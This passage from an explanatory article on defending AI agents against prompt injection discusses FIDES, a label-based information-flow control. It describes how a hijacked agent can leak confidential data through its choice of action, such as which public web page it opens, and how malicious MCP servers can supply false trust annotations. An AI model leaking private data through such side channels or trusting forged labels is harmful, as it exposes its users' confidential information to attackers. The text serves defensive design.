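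Private data can also leak through the agent's choice of action. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo and then opens one of two public web pages, depending on the memo's contents. The agent sends no text from the memo, but the owner of the pages learns which case applies. FIDES doesn't prevent this, because a rule strict enough to stop it would forbid almost all outside contact after the agent had read anything private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such leaks can be efficient, so an attacker might obtain much more than the single bit in this example.

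### Tools that supply no labels

Most MCP servers don't indicate whether their results are trustworthy. They can describe a tool with annotations, such as `openWorldHint` for a tool that deals with outside sources, but many servers leave them out. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that annotations are only hints and that a malicious server can provide false ones. In March 2026, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft.

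Microsoft has started to fill this gap. In May 2026 it released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). It also worked with GitHub to put labels in the `_meta` field of tool results and to add experimental support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. That support covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server.

For servers without labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds them. For each tool, someone has to describe the output, write a function that labels it, and choose a rule. A host can avoid this work with cautious defaults, marking results from outside sources as untrusted and results that require a login as private. These defaults are safe if the annotations are accurate, but an agent that reads its user's mail and the web would soon need approval for almost every message it sends.
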